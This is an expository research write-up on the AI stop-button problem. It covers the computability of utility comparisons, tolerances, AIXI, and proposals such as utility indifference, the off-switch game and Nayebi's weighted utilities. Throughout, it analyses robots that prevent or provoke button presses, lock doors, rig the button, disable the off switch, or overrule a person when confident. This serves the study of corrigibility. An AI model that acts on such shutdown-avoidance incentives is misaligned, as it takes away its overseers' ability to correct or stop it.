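But x equals 0 exactly when P never halts. No program can always decide whether a computable real equals 0, because it would solve the halting problem. No program can always decide whether two computable reals are equal either, because it could then decide whether a computable real equals 0 by comparing it with 0. For example, if P searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, then x equals 0 exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true.

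To test whether a computable real x is greater than another, y, a program can approximate both to within 1/2ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It stops when the fraction for x exceeds the fraction for y by more than 2/2ⁿ, because approximation errors can't account for a gap that large. If x is greater by d, the program stops at the latest when 4/2ⁿ is smaller than d. For Leave at 10 and Prevent at 9, n = 3 is enough, while the locked door at 10.01 and Leave at 10 may need n = 9. If x is equal to y or smaller, the program runs forever. Whether x is greater than y is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every yes but not every no. If x and y are known to differ, running the test in both directions at once always gives an answer.

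A program that may revise its answer can do slightly better. It outputs "equal", keeps looking for a gap between the numbers, and switches to "different" if it finds one. *A Galois Connection Between Turing Jumps and Limits* (Brattka, 2018) classes the equality test as computable with finitely many mind changes. The final answer is always right, but as long as it is "equal", nobody can be sure that it is final. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts, would decide at once whether the numbers are equal by determining whether the search for a gap ever ends.

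### Choosing between two actions

Suppose a robot's controller receives the expected utilities of Leave and Prevent as programs and must choose one action. No controller can always finish, always choose the better action if there is one, and always make the same choice when the same two values tie. To see why, let x be the number built from P, which is positive if P halts and 0 if P doesn't. If the controller chooses Leave when both actions are worth 10, let Leave be worth 10 and Prevent 10 + x. The controller then chooses Prevent if P halts and Leave if P doesn't, which would solve the halting problem. If it chooses Prevent at the tie, adding x to Leave instead has the same effect.

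Allowing the controller to answer inconsistently at ties doesn't help. Suppose it sees only fractions that approximate each action's value, and every fraction it receives is 10. It must choose after finitely many requests. Suppose it chooses Leave, and its most precise request allowed an error of at most 1/2ⁿ. The same fractions would have been accurate enough if Leave had been worth 10 and Prevent 10 + 1/2ⁿ, so the controller would still have chosen Leave and been wrong. Inspecting the code of the programs that compute the values doesn't help either, because those programs could simulate the controller and, once it chose an action at step n, add 1/2ⁿ to the value of the other action.

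This is an instance of the general theorem that every computable function of real numbers is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as one likes. A program produces each approximate answer after reading its input to limited precision, so the same answer must serve for all inputs that look alike at that precision. Brattka (2016), in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, attributes the theorem to Émile Borel, who stated it in 1912, before algorithms had a rigorous definition.

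If Leave is worth 10 and the value of Prevent rises from 9 to 11, the best achievable value is continuous and computable. It stays at 10 until Prevent's value passes 10, then rises smoothly to 11. The best action jumps from Leave to Prevent when Prevent's value passes 10, and is neither continuous nor computable.

### Finding the top of a hill

The same gap appears when an agent chooses from a continuous range, such as how fast to drive. *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees* (2025) cites a well-known result that a single program can compute the minimum value of any computable continuous function on a suitable region. But when a function reaches its minimum at more than one point, sometimes no program can compute any of those points. The same holds for maxima, since maximizing a function is equivalent to minimizing its negative.

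*Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) credits Ernst Specker with showing that the best point need not be computable. The paper finds the same problem with the rate distortion functions of information theory, which describe how far one can compress data for a given loss of quality. In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove that for several problems in artificial intelligence, finance and information theory, no program can even approximate the best point to within a certain constant error.

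A utility maximiser that can't tell which of two nearly equal utilities is higher loses hardly any utility by choosing the lower one. But the two actions may be very different, and the agent's owner may mind a great deal which it chooses if one is Leave and the other is Cause.

### Accepting a tolerance

A tolerance is a fixed margin within which an agent treats two expected utilities as equal. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses one to define an agent that always gets within a small ε of the best achievable value. The agent computes the value of every action to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest result. This computation always finishes.

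The rounding can then determine which of two nearly tied actions the agent chooses. With a tolerance of 0.02, the agent computes each value to within 0.01. Leave might come out at 10.008 and locking the door at 10.004, or the other way round. A designer who wants the agent to choose Leave in a near-tie needs a rule for detecting one. But an exact cutoff brings back the original difficulty, because a program can't always decide whether a difference is smaller than 0.02 if it may be exactly 0.02.

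The agent can avoid a comparison that never finishes by running two overlapping tests at once. One checks whether the difference is less than 0.02, and the other checks whether it is more than 0.01. At least one of these is true, so at least one test finishes, and the agent acts on whichever finishes first. It treats differences up to 0.01 as ties and prefers the higher value when the difference is 0.02 or more. Between 0.01 and 0.02, it may do either. However, two options that are each tied with a third may not be tied with each other. If the values are 10, 10.01 and 10.02, the agent treats each neighbouring pair as tied but prefers the last to the first. With three or more options, it therefore needs a further rule for choosing.

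If an agent has finitely many outcomes, and their utilities and probabilities are all explicit fractions, then its expected utilities are fractions too. The agent can compare them exactly using ordinary arithmetic, so it needs no tolerance.

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a forum post on updateless decision theory, considers an agent that searches for proofs of the utility each action would bring and takes the action with the highest proven utility. The post argues that this fails for real-valued utilities because the agent can't always compare them. It also says that an oracle would not help. However, a halting oracle can decide whether two computable reals are equal.

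The proposed remedy is for the agent to spend a fixed time searching for proofs that an action yields at least u, where u is a rational number. The agent then takes the action with the highest proven bound. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing 1,000. A reliable predictor has put 1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the second box. Given enough time, the agent proves that taking only the closed box yields at least 1,000,000, so it takes only that box.

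A commenter objected that time might run out before the agent had found precise enough bounds. He suggested finding an upper and a lower bound for each action and acting once the ranges no longer overlap. This picks the best action whenever all the utilities differ, but if the best two tie, their ranges never separate and the agent never acts. The author also warned that if the agent quickly proved it would not take only the closed box, any claim about what would follow from taking only that box would count as true, including that it was worth 0. The agent would then take both boxes. The commenter replied that a known safeguard prevents this by making the agent do whatever it has proved it won't do.

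### Ties in ideal agents

Research on ideal agents shows that much of the difficulty comes from ties. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter says its major drawback is that it is uncomputable.

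Leike and Hutter ask whether AIXI is at least limit computable, meaning that a program could keep giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, without any signal that they have settled. AIXI as usually defined is not limit computable, for two reasons. Its definition of long-run value counts only futures that never end, and it is hard to find out whether two actions are tied, even though picking one of them is easy if they are.

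An agent that knows its environment can compute the value of every action if the environment is computable and the agent discounts future rewards at a computable rate. Only ties can then prevent it from computing which action is best. Leike and Hutter show that under these conditions the exactly best behaviour is limit computable, while behaviour within any fixed tolerance of the best is computable. In general, their method for finding the exact best action needs one more level of halting oracle than computing the values does, and allowing a tolerance removes the extra level.

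A tolerance does not make AIXI computable. Suppose a program could reproduce AIXI's choices. Another program could then simulate an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would and a reward of 1 at every step after it deviates. AIXI would include this environment among those it considers and learn to predict that its own behaviour brings no reward. It would then do better by deviating, which contradicts the assumption that it already chose the best action. For one way of weighting the programs, even an agent within 1/9 of the best value, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have to solve the halting problem. With a better definition of long-run value, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable version of AIXI with a tolerance.

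Katayama instead restricts the agent to environments whose programs always finish. The agent can then compute the value of every action to any precision, and only the final comparison can run forever, when two values are equal. Reducing the weight of each program by a tiny random fraction, for example less than 1 part in 2⁶⁴, gives exact ties a probability of 0, so the comparison finishes with a probability of 1. However, this noise changes the agent's beliefs, and a tie created by utility indifference might survive it because the compensating term adjusts to those beliefs. Katayama adds that Q-learning, a common method for training agents, also compares real-valued estimates, and that people treat it as computable because they stop at some precision.

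Another approach can break ties at random. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above a given fraction. If the probability equals the fraction exactly, the oracle may answer either way, or at random. To choose between actions A and B with values between 0 and 1, the agent queries the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (value of A − value of B + 1)/2. It takes A if the oracle reports a probability above one half, and B otherwise. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle's answer may be random, but either action is then optimal.

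With such an oracle, an agent can always act optimally. But the designer can't control what it does at ties, since deterministic optimal rules are typically uncomputable even with the oracle. The oracle is only limit computable.

### Utilities with no upper limit

Expected utilities must also exist before they can be compared. De Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that for some agents they don't, even if every outcome has a computable utility. These agents, like AIXI, give every computable environment a probability above 0, and a program can calculate a lower bound for each probability. Their utility depends on the infinite sequence of observations they receive. If this utility has no upper bound and a program can find, for any number m, a finite sequence of observations that guarantees a utility above m, then the expected utility of every policy is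 infinite or undefined.

The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs returns. For any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. De Blanc turns each program that returns a number into an environment that runs the program and then gives the agent observations whose utility is at least that number, whatever the agent does. Because a simple procedure generates these environments, their probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function. The highest utilities among them grow as fast as B(n). For infinitely many of these environments, utility multiplied by probability is therefore at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite total.

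The agent can't rule out these environments from experience, because each can begin with exactly what the agent has observed. If the utility has no lower limit either, every expected utility is undefined. Comparing them within a tolerance doesn't help, since there are no finite values to compare.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its observations, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The utility function could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility has no upper limit, but every policy has a finite expected utility. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function above and below, which guarantees that every expected utility is finite.

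## What restricting utilities to computable reals does to the problem

A designer could require a general solution to return only utilities that are computable reals. No published paper or forum post appears to propose such a solution to the stop-button problem, so the derivations below are original except where a source is named. The requirement does have a precedent in the view that a rational agent's utility function should be a computable function of the ways the world could be. The forum post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes this view and argues against it.

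Restricting utilities to computable reals doesn't by itself remove the agent's reason to interfere with the button, although the difficulty of comparing computable reals suggests a design that helps a little. A designer whose solution works for other reasons might still want the restriction so that a program can approximate the utilities. This is usually possible.

### When the compensating term is computable

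Utility indifference adds a term to the utility function after a press:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

In the errand, every utility and probability is a fraction, so the term is a fraction too. More generally, suppose that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that all the utilities and probabilities are computable reals. A program can then calculate the term as follows:

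1. For each observation, find the utility of the best second action, using U_N if nobody has pressed the button and U_S if somebody has. This requires only a maximum, which a program can compute.
2. Multiply each result by the probability of its observation, and add up the cases with a press and the cases without one separately.
3. Divide each total by the probability of a press or of no press, whichever applies, and subtract one quotient from the other.

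Only the division can fail. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) shows that it succeeds if the event has positive probability and a program can decide whether the event has happened. The program doesn't need the value of the probability in advance, because it can compute closer and closer approximations until one establishes that the probability is above 0. If the probability is 0, this search never ends.

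A designer who knows a lower limit on the probability can work out how precisely the program must calculate. Suppose the utilities lie between −M and M, and the program computes a total and its probability p, each with an error of at most e. Dividing the total by p may then give a result that is wrong by about e(1 + M)/p. Prevent leaves a 1% chance of a press, so with utilities of up to 10, the division can magnify errors about 1,100 times. To get the result to within 0.01, the program must compute both the total and p to within about 0.000009.

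When the probability of a press is close to 0, tiny changes in the robot's beliefs can change the term enormously. Suppose a press can happen in only two ways. Either the robot's helper machine stops safely and shutdown is worth 1, or the helper keeps running and shutdown is worth −1,000. The term is 10 − 1 = 9 if only the safe way is possible, and 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 if only the damaging way is possible. An approximation that can't distinguish the probability of either kind of press from 0 is consistent with both values.

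Soares and colleagues proved that the robot chooses its first action by E[U_N | no press; a₁] alone, and after a press it follows U_S alone, so it never has to divide by the probability of a press. But it still has to divide by the probability of no press, which is 0 for any action that is certain to cause a press. If the robot considers pressing its own button and can't fail, the program that evaluates this action runs forever, which keeps the robot from choosing among its other actions.

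The designer could fix this by making the robot assume that every press has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The value of pressing the button would then depend entirely on what the robot expects in those rare failures, which is the kind of unstable estimate Hudson warned about.

Constructions that intervene on the button avoid the division. Holtman's correction and Hudson's transformation use long-run reward totals, which a program can compute if later rewards are discounted at a known rate. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 10, a program that stops adding after 88 steps gets within 0.01 of the total.

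*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that if an agent gives some probability to every computable environment, a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Adding the compensating term keeps the utility bounded. If U_N and U_S both lie between −M and M, the term lies between −2M and 2M, so the transformed utility lies between −3M and 3M.

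### Conditioning on exact measurements

The two-step model needs one compensating term for each first action, but Soares and colleagues note that an agent that acts and observes many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. Such a history might include the exact distance between the owner's hand and the button. If that distance can be any real number, each exact value usually has a probability of 0, and the ordinary formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. Mathematicians have a more general definition for this case, but it doesn't provide a method of calculation.

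Ackerman and colleagues prove that no general method exists for computing conditional probabilities, even when a program can approximate the unconditional ones to any accuracy. In their simplest example, a fair coin decides how a number between 0 and 1 is chosen. After heads, the number is a fraction picked at random from a numbered list of all the fractions in that range. After tails, it is a uniformly random point, which is almost certainly not a fraction. Given the exact number, the probability of heads is 1 if it is a fraction and 0 if it isn't. But every interval contains numbers of both kinds, so no finite number of digits can show which kind it is. If heads made the owner press the button, the exact number would be enough to tell whether a press was coming, but no program could work this out from the digits.

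This example depends on a probability that jumps everywhere, but the paper's main construction shows that smoother cases can also be uncomputable. The construction picks a program at random and then produces the digits of a number X. The digits copy those of a uniformly random number until the step at which the program halts, and then copy those of a second, biased number. If the program never halts, they copy the first number forever. Producing the first k digits requires running the program for only about k steps, so a computer can simulate the process. However, calculating how likely each program is, given X, would solve the halting problem. In a smoothed version, the conditional probabilities vary continuously with X but are still uncomputable.

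These results have limited relevance to a stop button, because a button is either pressed or unpressed and a digital sensor reports finitely many digits. If every possible reading has a positive probability, a program can simulate the world repeatedly and keep only the runs that match the reading. A reading with a probability of 0.01 needs 100 runs on average to produce a match.

Ackerman and colleagues prove that if a sensor adds independent noise with a bounded, computable density, the conditional probabilities given its reading are computable, even when those given the exact measurement are not. However, a designer can't always approximate the exact-measurement probabilities by reducing the noise, because no program can determine in general how small the noise must be for a given accuracy.

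### Presses that might come at any time

Suppose an agent runs indefinitely and its utility is 1 if someone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. This utility function is not computable, because a program that reads the history step by step can never rule out a later press, and so can never safely report 0. For a transformed utility to be a computable function of the whole history, a press must make less and less difference the later it comes, as it does when future rewards are discounted.

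The restriction also has benefits. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends Hutter's ideal agent AIXI from rewards to general utility functions, and requires these functions to be continuous because otherwise there may be no best policy. In its example, the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. Every computable function of the agent's histories is continuous, so requiring computable utilities rules this out. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, a computable utility function is also bounded, which avoids the infinite and undefined expectations that de Blanc found.

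When an agent has to learn about its environment, the best achievable value may not be computable even if its utility function is. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a way to approximate this value by interleaving the calculations for all policies and keeping the highest result so far. A real number is computable only if it can be approximated with a known error bound, and the running maximum alone doesn't provide one.

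### Why the incentive survives

The errand example already uses only computable reals, since 10, 9, 1, 0.4 and 0.01 are all rational. With these values, Prevent is worth 8.92 and Leave is worth 6.4. Anyone who claims that restricting utilities to computable reals removes the incentive to choose Prevent has to explain why it doesn't here.

Converting a utility function with uncomputable values wouldn't remove the incentive either. A designer could round each utility to a nearby fraction. An expected utility is a weighted average, so if no utility moves by more than 0.01, no expected utility does either, and the gap between two actions changes by at most 0.02. The gap of 2.52 between Prevent and Leave would stay between 2.50 and 2.54. To close it, the designer would have to move some utilities by at least 1.26, raising those that follow Leave and lowering those that follow Prevent, and would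 therefore need to know which action prevents a press.

Rescaling a utility function doesn't change an agent's preferences. Lopez-Wild proves that preferences have a computable utility function if they satisfy the usual axioms and a program, given any simple gamble, can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it and everything the agent considers strictly worse. This function is unique except that one can multiply it by a positive computable real and add another computable real. The theorem applies whether or not the agent resists shutdown, so if a robot prefers Prevent and its preferences meet these conditions, some computable utility function represents that preference exactly.

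Converting a utility function exactly to computable reals isn't always possible. A commenter on the forum post *does the utility function halt* suggested that with finitely many states of the world, any rational preferences have a computable utility function, because a program can look up each value in a table. The commenter then noticed an exception when the gambles involve uncomputable probabilities.

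For example, suppose that no coffee is worth 0, hot coffee is worth 1 and cold coffee is worth s, the uncomputable sum built from the halting problem. The robot is then indifferent between getting cold coffee for sure and getting hot coffee with probability s and no coffee otherwise. Multiplying the utilities by a and adding b gives b, a + b and as + b. If all three were computable, a program could recover s from them. So the designer has to replace s with a nearby computable number, which changes some of the robot's preferences. If the new number is within 0.01 of s, the change affects only choices between options whose expected utilities differ by 0.01 or less.

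### Whether the impossibility theorems need uncomputable numbers

The restriction would still be useful if it excluded the cases that the impossibility theorems rely on. The table lists what each argument needs.

| Result | What the argument uses | Effect of allowing only fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues' thresholds | Addition, multiplication and division by a positive number | A fixed shutdown value can still be too low or too high |
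| Thornley's First Theorem | Preferences and chances, with no utilities | None |
| Thornley's Second Theorem | A count of how many pairs can tie | None |
| Thornley's Third Theorem | Amounts that an agent will give up now for a later gain | The amounts can be fractions |
| Audere's circular preferences | Strict differences, such as 0.8 against 0.1 | None |
| Nayebi's proposition | Ordinary rewards up to a limit, and a replacement more than twice as large | The rewards can be 10 and 21 |
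| The proof that every solution is ad hoc | Which action the agent chooses | None |

Most of these arguments rely on strict inequalities. If one option is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change to the utilities, and every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. Some of the arguments also need ties, such as a robot's indifference about whether it touched the button, but these are easy to express with fractions.

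*Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* shows how little the utility values matter. Its solution uses only two, 1 for the best permitted behaviour and 0 for anything else. The post adds that the designer could lower the 1 to ½ when the button isn't pressed. The agent would then prefer a press to no press, but it would still make the same choices and solve the problem. The solution works because the designer has listed the forbidden actions.

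### Leaving the button alone when a comparison stays open

The best argument for computable reals uses the fact that a program can't always tell when two of them are equal. Suppose the designer makes Leave the default and lets the robot do something else only after it has confirmed that the alternative is better. Under utility indifference, Leave and Cause are both worth 10, so the robot can never confirm that Cause is better.

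Without a time limit, however, the agent may compute forever and never get the coffee, because it can neither confirm nor rule out that Cause is better. Katayama describes an agent that compares the values of its actions digit by digit until a deadline, then picks at random from those still tied. A designer could have it choose Leave instead.

The button's safety would then depend on the robot's computer being slow. Locking the door is worth 10.01, and confirming that this is more than 10 may take nine rounds of approximation. A robot with time for only three rounds will probably leave the door open, but the same robot with a faster processor will lock it. A slow computer gives no such protection in the original errand, where the gap is 2.52, because the robot can confirm a gap that large in the first round, when each value may still be wrong by one half.

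Katayama also points out that an agent needn't compare two values it already knows to be equal. If the robot can prove from the definition of the compensating term that two actions tie, it can take the default at once. This doesn't cover ties that arise by coincidence, or actions that are slightly better than the default.

A fixed tolerance handles both exact ties and near-ties, and it doesn't depend on the hardware. Suppose the robot computes every expected utility to within 0.005. It takes the default unless another option's computed value is more than 0.02 higher, in which case it takes the option with the highest computed value. These comparisons always finish because the computed values are fractions. The robot ignores any real advantage of up to 0.01 and leaves the default for any advantage above 0.03, while rounding determines what it does in between. Since it compares every option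 with the same default, it can't drift away from the default through a chain of near-ties.

| Case | Default | Alternative | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference: provoking a press | 10 | 10 | Leaves the button alone |
| Indifference: locking the door | 10 | 10.01 | Leaves the door open |
| Indifference: omitting the helper's stop circuit | 9.99 | 10 | Includes the circuit |
| Indifference: the rigged gamble | 10 | 12 | **Rigs the button** |
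| Hudson's reward: the neighbour's promise | 11.8 | 12.98 | **Provokes a press** |
| Untransformed utility: preventing a press | 6.4 | 8.92 | **Prevents the press** |

The design breaks the exact ties that indifference methods create, and it also helps when a safety measure lowers utility only slightly. If the designer makes the stop circuit the default, the robot will always include it when doing so lowers utility by no more than 0.01. In Carey's example, a robot gains a slight benefit from reusing the button's parts. With the direct path as its default, the robot would stay within reach of the button if that benefit were at most 0.01, but it would still leave if the benefit were above 0.03.

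The rigged gamble beats the default by 2, which is 100 times the tolerance. A larger tolerance wouldn't solve this in general, because the rigged gamble is worth as much as its best outcome. If heads had a utility of 1,000, so would the rigged gamble.

Scoring each action as if an intervention had left the button unpressed reduces the gamble to 6 and leaves Cause at 10 and the locked door at 10.01. The default and the tolerance then handle all three. This combination works equally well if the robot calculates only with fractions and can detect every tie exactly. With computable reals, the designer has to accept some tolerance or deadline, but must still add the rule that the robot leaves the button alone when a comparison is too close.

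### What a tolerance costs

Without a transformation, the tolerance in the original errand would have to exceed 2.52 to keep the robot from preventing a press. The robot would then also ignore large improvements in its work. For example, bringing breakfast as well might raise the value of the errand from 10 to 14. With a 0.6 chance of no press, this adds only 2.4 to the robot's expected utility, which is below the tolerance, so the robot wouldn't bring it.

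The figure of 2.52 also applies only to this errand. Let w be the value of the errand if the robot leaves the button alone, s the value of shutdown, q the chance of no press under Leave, δ the amount by which prevention raises that chance, and χ the cost of prevention. Then

gap = δ(w − s) − (q + δ)χ.

With w = 10, this gives 0.39 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = 2.52. If the errand is worth 20, the gap is 6.42. For very valuable tasks, the gap approaches 39% of the task's value, so the tolerance would have to grow with that value. If prevention could reduce the chance of a press from nearly 1 to nearly 0 with little loss of utility, the tolerance would have to be nearly as large as the value of the whole task.

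The designer could protect the task by applying a large tolerance only to actions that affect the button. The designer would then have to define those actions, and *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* argues that every solution needs such a definition in some form. Choosing a default for each decision already requires some of the same knowledge. For example, if the robot usually parks in front of the button and the designer makes parking there the default, the tolerance gives the robot a reason to stay in the way.

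A tolerance also makes the scale of the utility function matter. Multiplying all the utilities by 100 doesn't change the robot's preferences, but it makes locking the door worth 1 more than leaving it open. That difference exceeds the tolerance, so the robot locks the door. The designer therefore has to fix a scale, for example by requiring all utilities to lie between 0 and 1.

Discounting gradually shrinks the contribution of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 10, everything that happens after step 88 adds less than 0.01 to the total measured from the start. A robot that kept using this measure would find the options in every later choice too close in value to distinguish, and would take the default each time, however badly its work was going. It can avoid this by measuring the total from the current step instead.

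The size of each decision also matters. The robot leaves a door open if locking it is worth an extra 0.01, but it uses a single command that locks four such doors, because that is worth an extra 0.04. A robot that passes up an improvement of 0.01 in each of 100 decisions loses 1 unit of task value, as much as it would have given up to prevent a press.

Hudson's bonus for accepting shutdown also needs adjusting. In the exact theory, any positive bonus is enough. But if refusing shutdown were the default, a robot with this tolerance would keep refusing despite a bonus of 0.005, so the designer would have to set the bonus above 0.03 or make acceptance the default.

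When two options' utilities differ by less than the tolerance, the robot behaves as if it had a preferential gap. It doesn't prefer locking the door to leaving it open, and making the locked door slightly more useful may not change that. But the gap is narrow, and the robot still assigns every option a single number, so a large enough reward will always make it leave the default.

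## Solutions that give up a single fixed utility function

Three proposals give up a single fixed utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the robot uncertain about which utility function it should maximise. Nayebi combines five utility functions and ranks safety above the task. Thornley leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

In the earlier example of the off-switch game, the robot's plan was worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, so acting at once was worth 2 and waiting for the person to decide was worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the advantage of waiting over acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. Here it is 4. For a person who always decides correctly, they prove that

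Δ = the smaller of P(good) × average gain and P(bad) × average loss.

In the example, these are 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.4 × 10 = 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

An agent that is unsure of its utility function can normally replace the possibilities with their average and behave in the same way. The plan would then be worth 2, and the robot would treat a press as a random event. But averaging fails if the agent can learn more about the utility function. The robot can learn from the person's decision, so it has to keep the possibilities separate.

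A robot that is certain about the plan has nothing to learn from the person, so Δ is at most 0. It is 0 only if the person never makes a mistake. Even then, waiting is only as good as the robot's best alternative, so the robot has no incentive to keep its switch.

### Human error and growing confidence

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, and the robot believes with probability p that it is good. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e), and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). A robot that favours its plan waits only if e is less than 1 − p, so the person must be less likely than the robot to be wrong about the plan.

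| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acting at once | Waiting, person never wrong | Waiting, person wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²r − |μ|c.

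Here c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and r is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the plan's value. The robot would lose |μ|c by waiting if presses were unrelated to the plan's value, but it gains σ²r because a press carries information about that value.

For example, suppose the robot's belief has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4, and the person's judgement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. The person then overrules the robot 31% of the time. The two terms are 1.13 and 0.77, so the robot gains 0.36 by waiting. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the 31% unchanged but lowers the first term to 0.63. The robot now does better by 0.14 if it acts at once, because a press reflects the person's errors more than the plan's faults.

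The main objection is that the robot's incentive to defer fades as it learns. At 60% confidence, the robot in the table defers to a person who is wrong 5% of the time, but above 95% it stops deferring. A designer could keep the robot unsure by making it treat its evidence about people as less reliable than it is, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful. The robot is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

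One reply is that a robot whose confidence is justified should sometimes overrule a less reliable person, as the car carrying a toddler should. But people want a stop button partly because the robot's confidence may not be justified, and the robot calculates Δ from the same beliefs that may be wrong. A better reply is that high stakes can make even a confident robot wait. At 99% confidence and with a 5% error rate, the robot still waits if the loss from a bad plan is raised from 10 to more than about 52. Thorstad relies on this effect when he argues that a warning of catastrophe should make an agent more willing to stop.

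A tolerance for small advantages gives little extra protection. If waiting is the default, acting at once can be better by at most 10e, where e is the person's error rate. A robot that ignores advantages of up to 0.01 is therefore sure to keep waiting only if the person is wrong no more than once in a thousand decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult them, and decide for itself whether to go ahead.

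### Options that people cannot rank

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns what the person wants. The person sends the robot a list of their choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. From these choices, the robot estimates a probability distribution over the person's utility function. It can then cook a new recipe, keep the old one or let the person decide. The person chooses reliably between recipes that differ greatly in value, but almost at random between recipes of nearly equal value.

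Their results agree with those of the original game. An uncertain robot always does best by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring, and the best choice for an uncertain robot depends on the size of its uncertainty and of the person's errors.

The paper also adds a penalty for communication. If deferring requires another message, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who never errs. Without the penalty, deferring was worth as much to the robot as not deferring, so any penalty makes deferring worse. For example, if both were worth 10 and the penalty were 0.01, deferring would be worth 9.99. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise messages to the robot.

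In another version, the person's judgement has a tolerance: they can't distinguish two recipes whose values differ by no more than a fixed amount, so they keep both as options. Deferring then yields a pair of possible values, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision. Suppose the new recipe is worth 6, the old one is worth 5.8, the tolerance is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.1. Deferring yields 5.9 or 5.7, both less than 6, so a robot that knows the values cooks the new recipe without asking. An uncertain robot needs a rule for comparing a pair of values with a single one. Under a cautious rule, it defers only if the lower expected value in the pair is at least as high as the expected value of every alternative. A more permissive rule uses the higher value in the pair instead.

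People may also have several conflicting utilities, such as taste and health. The robot can then rule out an option only if another dominates it, and otherwise it may be undecided. Deferring is always dominated if the robot is certain and the person makes mistakes, and never dominated if the robot is uncertain and the person makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often in this setting, because several utilities are harder to learn than one.

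They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three robots that used different approximations of their uncertainty did defer, and they made similar decisions. The paper counts any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, but a robot that acts without asking may leave the switch working.

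### Nayebi's five utilities

Human error matters much less in Nayebi's design, because the agent earns utility directly for waiting. The agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which it also sends messages to the person, and it maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. The table gives example weights that meet Nayebi's conditions when the task utility is between −10 and 10.

| Utility | What it scores | Values | Example weight |
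|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval instead of acting or switching off unasked | −1 or +1 | 700 |
| Switch access | Any change in the expected chance that the switch works | −1 to 0 | 500 |
| Truthfulness | Whether everything the agent tells the person is true | −1 or +1 | 400 |
| Caution | How far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals | −1 to 0 | 300 |
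| Task | Success at the ordinary task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

Acting without approval reduces the deference part of the total by 1,400. The agent could gain at most 1,120 in return (800 from truthfulness, 300 from caution and 20 from the task), so it waits. A lie loses 800 and could gain at most 320 from caution and the task. If the smallest possible breach of caution scores −0.1, it loses 30, which is still more than the 20 the task could add.

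Theorem 1 covers one round, with exact utilities and an agent that always finds the best policy. Such an agent waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids unnecessary impact. Within these limits, it does its task as well as it can. These conclusions hold even if the person makes mistakes, so an agent that is 99% sure of its plan still waits for a person who is wrong 5% of the time.

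The agent also obeys a careless person. In Nayebi's example, the plan is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but the person approves everything, so the agent carries out the plan. Nayebi proves that the expected task utility is at least 0 if shutdown does no harm on average and the person stops every plan that looks worse than shutdown.

The conditions on the weights don't cover access to the switch, and the proof assumes that waiting never damages it. If a robot could block the button while it waited, and this reduced by 1% the chance that the switch works, the robot would lose only 5, and a task gain of 6 would outweigh that.

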